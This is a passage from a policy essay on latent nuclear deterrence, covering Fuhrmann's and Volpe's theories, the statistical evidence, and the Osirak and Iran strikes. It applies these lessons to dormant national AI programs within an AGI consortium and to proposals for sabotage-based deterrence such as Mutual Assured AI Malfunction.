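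The warning combined a threat with a promise, since a country that left Yugoslavia in peace would not have to face a Yugoslav bomb. Any deterrent needs both, because the other side has to believe that the defender can do it serious harm, that there is some chance it will, and that holding back will avert the harm. Nuclear-armed states can usually make the promise credible, because few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear strike. A latent state has more difficulty, because its neighbors may suspect that it will build the bomb whatever they do.

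### Three kinds of threat

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons rather than to use them. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared in 1961 that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Allies also use this threat on their own protectors. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) describes how Spain, then outside NATO, showed the American secretary of state a 1973 study that found Spain could build a bomb quickly. Spain was implying that the United States should do more to protect it.

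This kind of threat works only on governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Most do, because a newly armed state limits what others can do with their own forces, adds to the risk of an accidental launch, and embarrasses the leaders who failed to prevent its arming. But Fuhrmann points out that President Trump has endorsed a Japanese bomb. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer use the prospect of a bomb to pressure Washington.

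In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. The threat can be plausible despite the delay, because governments tend to consider nuclear weapons only when a war drags on. President Nixon's nuclear alert during the Vietnam War came about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. If China or North Korea attacked Japan, a long war might give Japan enough time to build a bomb.

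In deterrence by doubt, others cannot tell whether a state already has a weapon. Iraq started a crash program after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. It had none when the American-led coalition launched its ground attack in February. The coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, had feared that Iraq might have a bomb, but the coalition attacked anyway, which shows the limits of deterrence by doubt.

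Kukoč's warning mixed the first two kinds of threat. He spoke of Yugoslavia arming itself, which is deterrence by proliferation, and of a world war, which implied the country would use the weapons.

### Why delay weakens the threat

Delay is the main obstacle to all this. Fuhrmann makes the argument in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. A latent state deters an attack if

B < p × d × C

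where B is what the attacker expects to gain, C is the harm the punishment would do, p is the probability that the punishment ever comes, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much less people care about harm in the future. A longer breakout time lowers both p and d.

The probability falls because the attacker has more time to prevent the punishment by imposing sanctions, offering aid or bombing the plants. If it wants to conquer the country or overthrow its government, it only has to finish before the bomb is ready. Against a state five years from a bomb, it could fight a four-year campaign without facing nuclear retaliation. Conquest can be much faster than that. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. To deter an attack that fast, a latent state would have to assemble a bomb within days, which Fuhrmann thinks is probably impossible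 for any country without nuclear weapons today.

Discounting weakens deterrence most when the threat is only to acquire weapons. That harm is moderate, and the leader who provoked it may have left office by the time it arrives. A nuclear strike would still be a catastrophe 18 months later, so discounting weakens the threat of a delayed attack much less.

A potential attacker also has to foresee the danger. Michael Quinlan, a former British defense ministry official, thought it unwise to count on every government to do so.

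The second obstacle is that carrying out the threat would harm the state that makes it. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces from 1940 to 1996. A few crude bombs would cost far less, so sanctions and damaged alliances probably deter most states more than the expense does. A state can also carry out the threat only once, and is then unlikely to give up its weapons. South Africa is the only country that has dismantled nuclear bombs it built itself.

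The third obstacle is instability, since a rival that feels threatened may attack first or build its own bomb.

### What makes the threat believable

Fuhrmann argues that a latent state needs three things to overcome these obstacles: the means to make fissile material, high stakes, and restraint. They improve its chances but do not guarantee success.

An enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the time a state needs to build a bomb. Of 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and those seven took an average of 15 years to build a large plant. A state that already has a plant can therefore be more than a decade ahead of a state starting from nothing. The plant also reminds other governments that a bomb is possible. Building it is better evidence of resolve than a speech, because it is expensive and attracts foreign pressure.

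An active program seems to give a state more influence than past achievement does. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb in about the same time. Other governments worried about Argentina, which was working on enrichment, but Fuhrmann finds no indication that they worried about a bomb from Belgium, which had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974.

High stakes make it believable that a state would accept the consequences of breaking out. During the Falklands War of 1982, American officials predicted that a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee that Argentina sought nuclear weapons. The stakes were much lower when Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, and nobody could have expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

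Restraint means convincing others that the state will not build a bomb unless someone gives it a reason. A state can show restraint by joining the NPT, accepting inspections and avoiding work on explosives. Fuhrmann counts a program as unrestrained only if the leadership has decided to build the bomb, has made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to turn back. Deterrence by proliferation requires restraint, because a rival gains nothing by holding back if the state will build the bomb anyway. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because a state that proves it has no bomb removes the uncertainty that deters its rivals.

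Yugoslavia clearly had high stakes, and Kukoč offered some reassurance by making the bomb conditional on an attack. Yugoslavia's weakness was its laboratory-scale plant, since Fuhrmann expects such plants to give less influence than ones that can supply a whole bomb. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia in the following years, but that could have had many causes, so the case shows how a government used the strategy without showing that it worked.

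In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to succeed. All three are proposed founders of MacAskill's AGI project.

### What the statistics show

Many leaders believe in latent deterrence. A secret 1978 Brazilian document said that the capacity to build a bomb increased the country's bargaining power, and Spanish officials in the 1980s thought that Spain's capacity deterred countries in North Africa. Researchers have tested these beliefs by comparing countries with and without latency.

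Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost nuclear* (2015) tested whether countries with an enrichment or reprocessing plant were less likely to be targets of militarized disputes, which range from threats and displays of force to actual fighting. It added this measure of latency to an existing statistical model of nuclear weapons and conflict, using data on pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000. Countries with latency were less likely to become targets, even when the model accounted for active weapons programs. Fuhrmann and Tkach called the result preliminary and said that it might be only a correlation.

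*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The study used a different research design and tested several military and bargaining outcomes. It found that latency had no significant effect on whether a country became the target of a violent dispute, and that it made American sanctions more likely.

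Fuhrmann then designed new tests that separate restrained programs from unrestrained ones. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) covers fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) gives figures for foreign policy preferences, measured by how similarly two rivals voted at the United Nations. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in voting between rivals when one gained latency with the change in similar pairs where neither did.

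| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Pairs of countries, 1945–2000 | Becoming the target of any militarized dispute | Nearly 40% less likely with latency |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Countries with and without latency | Becoming the target of a violent dispute | No significant effect |
| Fuhrmann | Rivals before and after one gained latency, 1946–2010 | Similarity of votes at the UN | 8–12% closer with a restrained program, 10–32% further apart with an unrestrained one |

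The improvement with a restrained program lasted at least the first six years. Fuhrmann also reports that countries with restrained programs had fewer crises, that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and that U.S. allies with such programs eventually received more American troops. Deterrence was much less reliable with unrestrained programs.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Latency might discourage a rival from making threats or moving troops without affecting the rarer disputes that turn violent. The unit of comparison also seems to matter. Researchers who later used Fuhrmann and Tkach's data to study individual countries year by year, instead of pairs of countries, found that latency had no significant effect on whether a state became a target, but that latent states started more disputes.

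A study that averages over restrained and unrestrained programs could also find no effect, even if latency mattered in every case. In the voting results, the middle of the range is a 10 percent improvement for restrained programs and a 21 percent decline for unrestrained ones. If two thirds of latent states had restrained programs, the two effects would nearly cancel.

The newer tests support a causal claim better than the older ones because they follow the same rivals over time, which removes fixed differences between countries, such as geography. They still assume that rivals would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That is doubtful, since a large plant takes years to build and a rival can change its policy before the plant opens. A program's apparent restraint may also be the result of better relations rather than the cause, because a government whose relations with a rival are improving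 has less reason to race for a bomb.

The evidence is also limited. Only 33 countries have ever had latency, and the rivalries and alliances that drive states toward it also affect their risk of conflict, which makes the effect of latency hard to isolate. Fuhrmann's own theory predicts that the benefits will be small and inconsistent. The statistics reasonably support the conclusion that latency with restraint often accompanies somewhat better relations and may help cause them. They give much weaker support to the idea that latency can stop a determined attacker.

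The United States has responded to latency with both sanctions and cooperation. Mehta and Whitlark found that latent states faced more sanctions, but they also describe work with the political scientist Eleonora Mattiacci which found that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states with open programs. Japan received significant military and economic assistance after 1972 while it kept an open civilian program. A state that wants to be rewarded for its capacity therefore has a reason to show it.

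### Whether a state can be too close to the bomb

In *Leveraging Latency*, the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2023) asks when states have successfully used latency to threaten superpowers into making concessions. Obtaining concessions is harder than deterrence because the state has to make others act, not just persuade them to leave things as they are.

In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) argues that the state must show that it is willing to build the bomb, but also convince the other side that it will stop if it gets what it wants. A state with little technology cannot make the threat believable. As it gets closer to a bomb, the threat becomes stronger but the promise becomes harder to believe, so the state has to give up more to prove that it will stop. At some point it would have to give up more than the other side's concessions are worth.

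Volpe finds a "sweet spot" between these extremes. In South Korea, Japan and North Korea, it was consistently around the ability to produce fissile material. Japan used the prospect of an unrestricted civilian nuclear program in its negotiations for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. Libya had developed its centrifuges in secret and did not plan to bargain with them, but in 2003 it gave them up in exchange for relief from sanctions.

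Fuhrmann replies that being closer to a bomb improves deterrence, as long as the state can still reassure others. Fuhrmann thinks even a state with a large plant can do this, through treaties and by avoiding work that is useful only for weapons. Japan's case supports this view, since it has more than enough plutonium for a bomb and few governments think it is building one. Iran's case suggests that a state that fails to reassure others risks being attacked. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged Iran well placed technically but noted that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. Israel and the United States attacked it two months later.

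Volpe is mainly concerned with states that offer to give up or limit their capacity in exchange for something, an offer that is worth little if the state could quickly rebuild what it gave up. Fuhrmann is mainly concerned with states that keep their capacity and want to be left alone. Both think that a threat fails when others expect the state to carry it out whatever they do. They disagree about how much being technically close to a weapon creates that expectation by itself. The contrast between Japan and Iran suggests that a state's history and alliances matter at least as much.

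### Threats from inside an AI consortium

Fuhrmann and Volpe write only about nuclear programs, but a member of an AGI consortium could use its dormant program in similar ways. The closest parallel is deterrence by proliferation. The member would promise to stay out of frontier AI as long as the consortium treated it fairly, and threaten to restart its program if the consortium withheld benefits or one state took control.

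Such a threat could matter even if the member had no hope of catching up. A central aim of Forethought's plan is to give the project at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, perhaps for a few months at a time. A second serious program would make every pause riskier, and the member could make slowing down unsafe just by getting close enough to a dangerous capability. However, the member would also expose itself to the accidents that the treaty was meant to prevent.

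A member's threat to restart its AI program is more believable when it has less to lose. Under Forethought's plan, a country that breaks the training ban loses all AI-related trade. A member with good access to the consortium's models would hardly give them up over a disputed invoice, so the consortium could slight it in many minor ways without provoking a restart. But a complete cutoff would remove the member's main reason to comply, because the remaining penalty for restarting would be small.

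In MacAskill's design, the project would spread its data centers across the founding members' territories, with half of the capacity in the United States. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches that shut the data centers down. A switch works at once, so it avoids the delay that weakens latent deterrence. But a government that had seized the data centers on its own soil might be able to disconnect the switches there. A dormant program would then be a slower fallback.

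AI latency can also work by denial, which means making an action less useful to the other side instead of punishing it. Ward-Jackson and McBride's "good enough" model is an example, because a foreign supplier would gain little by cutting the country off. Denial doesn't require a country to threaten anyone or match the frontier, so it is probably the most dependable influence that AI latency offers. Nuclear latency has no close equivalent, because an unfinished bomb can't help stop an invasion.

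Deterrence by delayed attack carries over poorly from nuclear weapons to AI. Unlike a first nuclear bomb, a hastily trained model used for cyberattacks would have to get past defenses built with the consortium's better models, and it might achieve very little.

A state might create doubt more easily with AI than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors cannot prove that no secret copy of a model exists. But a member that encouraged such doubts would risk its benefits, which depend on verified compliance. It would also make a threat to restart less useful, because the other members might assume it had already restarted.

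### Bargaining for a place in the project

Latent capacity may be more useful before a consortium exists. MacAskill lists several threats that other democracies could use to persuade the United States to share control of AGI. They could threaten to build their own program, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the aircraft maker that European countries created to compete with American manufacturers. If they had enough time to develop the capacity, they could then threaten to race ahead with less care or to sell model weights to China.

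They could also buy as many chips as possible and announce that they would use them only in a joint project. This comes close to Volpe's sweet spot. Washington would see from the chips that the buyers could act alone, and would learn from the announcement how to prevent it. The promise is weak by itself, since the buyers could use the same chips for a national program the next day. They could strengthen it by putting the chips under joint inspection from the start.

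Buying chips is also a weaker signal than building an enrichment plant. Chips earn money from commercial customers, so a government may buy them without considering a rival program. The comparison between Argentina and Belgium suggests that Washington would take more notice of a team actively preparing for large training runs, because few companies would fund that preparation under a ban.

Some of the proposed founders could apply pressure in other ways. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, and several governments could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or to close their markets to American AI products. These measures would take effect sooner than a new AI program would. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI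 is close. The threats may not need to be very believable, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so give up little by agreeing.

The other democracies would have more influence together, since few of them have enough chips to threaten to start a serious program alone. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before they approach Washington.

A state outside the coalition could offer restraint in exchange for entry or better terms. Forethought's plan already pays outsiders for restraint, but the payment does not depend on how much they could have built. The plan sets aside 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1 percent of their combined population would receive about 0.08 percent of the equity, whether or not it had any chips.

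Under this formula, states have no reason to build up capacity just to sell it, but a capable outsider such as China has reason to ask for more. If the project made a special deal with one such state, others would learn that latent capacity wins better terms.

### When the consortium's lead makes the threat empty

A threat to restart works only if the state can finish in time. The consortium's lead becomes decisive once whoever controls the consortium can block a new program or make it irrelevant. If that happens before the state has trained its model, p in the inequality falls to zero. The consortium is then like an invader who wins before the defender's bomb is ready, although it may not have used force.

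Suppose a member discovers that one state has taken over the project, and that the project will have a decisive lead in 12 months. The member has 100,000 chips and needs 289 days to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, so it would have to start training within 76 days and finish without anyone interrupting the run. If it first had to build a data center, which takes at least four months, it would be too late. With training methods five times as efficient, the run would take only 58 days, and the member would have time to build the data center and train the model. Even then, a model of that size might no longer be good enough to matter.

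The unusually large training runs in MacAskill's plan are meant to put the consortium decisively ahead of the competition. That lead gives the project room to be careful, but it also takes away the members' power to threaten to restart their national programs if the project mistreats them.

A member might also lack either the time or the justification to restart its program. If the consortium slowly reduced the member's access, it would have months or years to respond, but each step might seem too small to justify breaking the treaty. If one state seized the whole project, the stakes would easily justify a restart, but the member might have almost no time left and might not learn of the takeover until it was complete. Nuclear latency has the same weakness against a sudden invasion, but an invasion is easier to detect.

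A state's bargaining position can change even if it builds nothing. As training methods improve, the same chips bring it closer to any fixed capability, so a state in Volpe's sweet spot may move past it, and others may stop believing its promises. The consortium's progress may meanwhile be making the state's threats less useful, whereas Japan's plutonium has not lost its value in this way.

The best time for a prospective member to use its latent capacity is probably before it signs, while a rival program is still plausible and the United States still needs partners. It could then trade the threat of a rival program, which will weaken, for rights that may last longer, such as votes, guaranteed access and a kill switch that the host government cannot disconnect.

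## When latent capacity provokes attack or imitation

The capacity that gives a state influence also worries its neighbors. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their responses leave everyone worse off. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and moving first brings an advantage.

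Nuclear latency often meets both conditions. A state that enriches uranium as insurance uses the same centrifuges as a state that plans to build a bomb, and a neighbor that waits for proof may act too late. A dormant AI program would raise the same suspicion, and other members of the consortium could respond by building their own reserves or trying to disable the program.

### How a government decides on a preventive attack

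A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability. It first becomes suspicious, usually of a plant that could serve a weapons program. Its suspicion becomes urgent when the chance to act seems to be closing, for instance because the rival is about to start a reactor or move its centrifuges underground.

The government then weighs how long an attack would delay the program against the harm it could cause. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex, but it feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul.

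The target's reaction is the hardest part to predict. Suppose a hedging state needs six months to build a bomb and has a 5 percent chance each year of deciding to do so. On average it will decide after 20 years and have a bomb after 20.5. The table shows what happens if an attack doubles the building time to a year.

| Target | Average time to a bomb without an attack | Average time to a bomb after an attack |
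|---|---|---|
| Has already decided to build | 6 months | 1 year |
| Hedges, and the attack does not change its mind | 20.5 years | 21 years |
| Hedges, and the attack doubles its yearly chance of deciding | 20.5 years | 11 years |

An attack on a state that has already decided to build delays it by six months. An attack on a hedging state gains six months at best and could lose almost ten years. In this example, attacking the hedging state backfires if it raises the yearly chance of a decision to build from 5 percent to more than about 5.1 percent.

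The numbers are invented, and a government may care more about the next two years than about the average. It may also expect to attack again whenever the target rebuilds. But the example shows why the case for an attack depends so much on the target's intentions, and the attacker usually knows less about those than about the target's buildings.

### Osirak and Iraq's secret program

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Israel chose to attack before Iraq started the reactor, since bombing a running one could have spread radioactive material over the city.

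Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq lost its reactor and never obtained a bomb. They argue that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Critics reply that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium for a bomb. French technicians worked there and the IAEA inspected it, so Iraq would have had trouble diverting material unnoticed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that before 1981 Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build a bomb but had no firm program to build one. After the attack, Saddam started a secret weapons program with far more money and people. It turned to enriching uranium at sites that foreign intelligence agencies mostly missed. Inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

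The two accounts are partly compatible. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but finds that it also strengthened the decision to build a bomb. The program was badly run, yet Iraq was close to a weapon a decade later. The evidence that the attack intensified Iraq's effort is stronger than the evidence that it prevented an Iraqi bomb, since war and inspections ended the program. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have gone on hedging if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

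### The attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day.

Israel's attacks continued until 24 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The attacks also damaged an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were unaffected, including the Bushehr power reactors. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*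 (2025) reports a think tank's estimate that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In March the IAEA saw from satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant were damaged and that a heavy water plant at Khondab was severely damaged. Another strike damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr.

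The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds that the two campaigns also hit sites linked to weapons work, which the IAEA's report does not cover.

In June 2026 the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The fighting eased but did not stop. American forces struck again in early November while President Trump was claiming progress in the talks (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026).

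### How much time the attacks bought

Officials disagreed about how far the June 2025 attacks had set Iran back, partly because they measured different things. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the earliest American estimate, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collected several others. The last row comes from Middle East Eye (2026), which cites Reuters.

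| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Setback to the nuclear program | A few months |
| IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, June 2025 | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again | A matter of months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons | Many years |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | Setback to the nuclear program | One to two years |
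| US intelligence agencies, 2025 and again in May 2026 | Time Iran would need to build a bomb | About 9–12 months, up from 3–6 |

The intelligence agencies estimated that the June 2025 attacks added roughly six months to Iran's breakout time. After two months of war in 2026, the agencies had not lengthened their estimate of that time.

The delay is short because the most valuable material, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, probably survived. Goldston calculates that Iran could enrich it to weapon grade with 175 advanced centrifuges, less than 1 percent of the number that the June attacks reportedly disabled.

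Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran would not need large vehicles to move it. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the material at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

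Much of Iran's expertise probably survived too. Israel said it had killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran had spent decades training people to build and run centrifuges. Grossi predicted that Iran could soon enrich uranium again, citing its remaining industrial and technological capacity.

### What inspectors could no longer see

The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran canceled them in November after the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. According to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026), Iran still let inspectors visit undamaged sites. The second war then interrupted those visits as well.

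By November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. Reuters reported that the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. In September the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto sanctions.

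Iran told the IAEA in February that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". A state that expects another attack has reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, whether or not it wants a bomb. But hiding the uranium also makes a covert weapons program easier, which gives the state's enemies another reason to attack.

Satellite images from early 2026 show how hard it is to tell the difference. The IAEA saw vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The Iranians could have been repairing damage, protecting the entrance or removing uranium. The agency asked for an inspection on 6 February, but Iran refused the same day, and the second war began on 28 February.

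Khamenei had said publicly that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, so his death may have removed one source of restraint. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be getting stronger. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. Iran has not announced a decision to build a bomb, and the outside world is now less likely to detect such a decision.

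### Which latent states others attack

Fuhrmann finds that latency without restraint carries a significant risk of preventive attack. Iranian leaders had expected latency to protect them. Fuhrmann quotes former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, "to attack Iran would be foolhardy".

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks more directly in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the target before, if the two states' foreign policies diverged widely, and if the target was highly autocratic. All three conditions applied to Israel and Iraq in 1981. These conditions also help to explain why no state has bombed Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, despite the country's plutonium.

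Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 complicates the simple rule that restraint protects a state. That March, American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so its program still counted as restrained by Fuhrmann's definition. But Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed and had left inspectors' questions unanswered for years, so its restraint was hard to believe. A latent state's safety seems to depend on whether its most worried enemy believes it is restrained, and a single reason for doubt may be enough to undermine that belief.

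### Whether latency spreads

A neighbor that cannot stop a latent state may copy it instead. According to Fuhrmann, restrained latency makes a state's rivals less likely to build nuclear weapons, whereas an unrestrained program leads to arms races. Restrained latency could discourage a rival that expects the latent state to match any bomb it builds, because the rival would pay for a weapon and gain little security.

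But Fuhrmann's result concerns weapons programs, and a rival can also respond by acquiring its own latency. Whitlark and Mehta found that enduring rivalries drive states toward latency, which suggests that some rivals do respond this way. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb, and the Saudi government has since sought the right to enrich uranium. Latency could therefore reduce the number of states that build weapons while increasing the number that are able to.

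A world with many latent nuclear states is calmer than one with many nuclear arsenals, but the calm may not last. If one latent state builds a weapon, the others can follow faster because they have already prepared.

### The threat to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect preventive attacks to become a normal part of competition over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

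Their argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that builds it could dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to act early. They also have the means, because advanced AI depends on large, complicated facilities that outsiders can find and disrupt. So no state should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

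Interference could range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centers, although Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They estimate that building data centers deep underground to protect them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

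Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already in this situation, but that it needs care to remain stable. They recommend that governments agree on how serious each kind of interference is, so that a minor act does not start a war. They also want governments to build large data centers away from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks a facility that merely serves customers. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections without revealing secrets to the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

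The threat of sabotage would apply first to an AGI consortium itself. Hendrycks and colleagues class an international project as a less discussed variant of seeking a monopoly on advanced AI. Their main objection is to an American national project, which they say China would not passively accept. In MacAskill's design the United States controls most decisions, so an excluded China might see little difference between the consortium and a national project. China could threaten sabotage without a dormant AI program of its own. It would mainly need good spies and hackers, though it would lose its benefits under Forethought's plan if it attacked.

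### Why sabotage may not deter

Deterrence by sabotage works only if a rival can tell when a project is becoming dangerous. The IAEA could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, at least until 2025. AI has no comparable measure. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can show that a data center is growing, but not whether its owner has found a much better training method. A rival could therefore miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

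Inspections would help, but Iran's experience shows that they can also expose targets. A list of data centers and their uses would reassure honest rivals, but it would also show an attacker where to strike. States might share such information only if they already trust one another not to use it that way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of sabotage to make states more open, but Iran became more secretive after June 2025.

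AI capacity is also easier to disperse than a centrifuge program. An attacker could never be sure of destroying every copy of a model's weights, and a state can spread its chips among commercial data centers so that there is no single target. However, training one large model across distant sites is slower and harder than training it at one.

Better training methods would shorten the delay from an attack. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and an attacker destroys half of them. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the central rate in Epoch AI's estimate, the surviving chips will be as useful as the original 100,000 after about seven and a half months. Across Epoch AI's range of twofold to sixfold, recovery would take between five months and a year. Destroying 90 percent of the chips would delay the state by about two years at the central rate. The state could shorten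 these delays by buying or requisitioning replacements.

The Iranian, Iraqi and North Korean examples also concern states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The most likely rivals for AI dominance, the United States and China, both have large nuclear arsenals. Neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war, and each would know that the other was reluctant to do so. Covert sabotage is less risky and may slow some projects, but it is harder to use as a warning when the government responsible cannot admit to it. It may therefore not reliably deter states from starting such projects.

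### Whether dormant programs would be safer

A rival can attack an active program's training run, and it knows roughly how long it has because the model isn't useful until the run finishes. A dormant program has no run to interrupt and no obvious moment to attack. Its chips would be serving hospitals, banks and shops, many of them perhaps in the attacker's own country. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spare data centers that serve such customers.

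The earlier arithmetic is also a reason to leave a dormant program alone. An attack would delay the program only modestly, and it could convince a government that had been content to wait that it needed its own advanced AI. Iraq intensified its pursuit of nuclear weapons after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and an attack on a dormant AI program might provoke a similar response.

These arguments hold only while others believe the program is dormant and expect enough time to react if it restarts. If a forbidden training run would take most of a year, the other members could wait for clearer evidence. With ten times as many chips, the same run would take about a month. If detecting it took just as long, they would be too late to stop it, so some might want to disable the program in advance. A larger reserve of chips would protect the country better if the consortium failed, but it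 also gives others more reason to attack first.

Consortium members would probably first use sanctions and loss of access against one another, since they would trade with one another and many would be allies. Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that force is unlikely between friendly governments. A country outside the consortium with a record of conflict with its leading members would be in more danger of attack, even if its program was no more advanced than a member's.

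### Whether one reserve would lead to others

Inside a consortium, imitation is a more likely problem than attack. A member that learned of another's dormant program would see that it had given up an option the other had kept. It could copy the program cheaply and without accusing anyone of cheating.

Each new reserve would add to the suspicion. Suppose each of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan thinks every other founder's reserve has an independent 5 percent chance of hiding a plan to break out. A founder would then put the chance of at least one such plan at 5 percent if one other founder had a reserve, and at 34 percent if all eight did, even though none of them had become less trustworthy.

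Fuhrmann's result for restrained programs suggests that mutual readiness might hold everyone back. Each member would know that breaking out could set off eight other programs, which might be enough to make it wait. This works for nuclear weapons because a second country's bomb is still useful even if it arrives a year after the first. With AI, a short lead might be decisive, and later programs might not matter. Each member would then have reason to break out as soon as it suspected another of doing so, and a reserve meant as insurance could make the whole group quicker to race.

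## How an agreement can limit latency and tell hedging from cheating

An honest reserve and a planned breakout can rely on the same chips and engineers, so their presence alone doesn't reveal cheating. To guard against it, an agreement can limit how much capacity members keep. It can also forbid specific acts that an honest member has no need to commit, so that any violation serves as a warning. Nuclear agreements have mostly relied on forbidding acts rather than limiting capacity.

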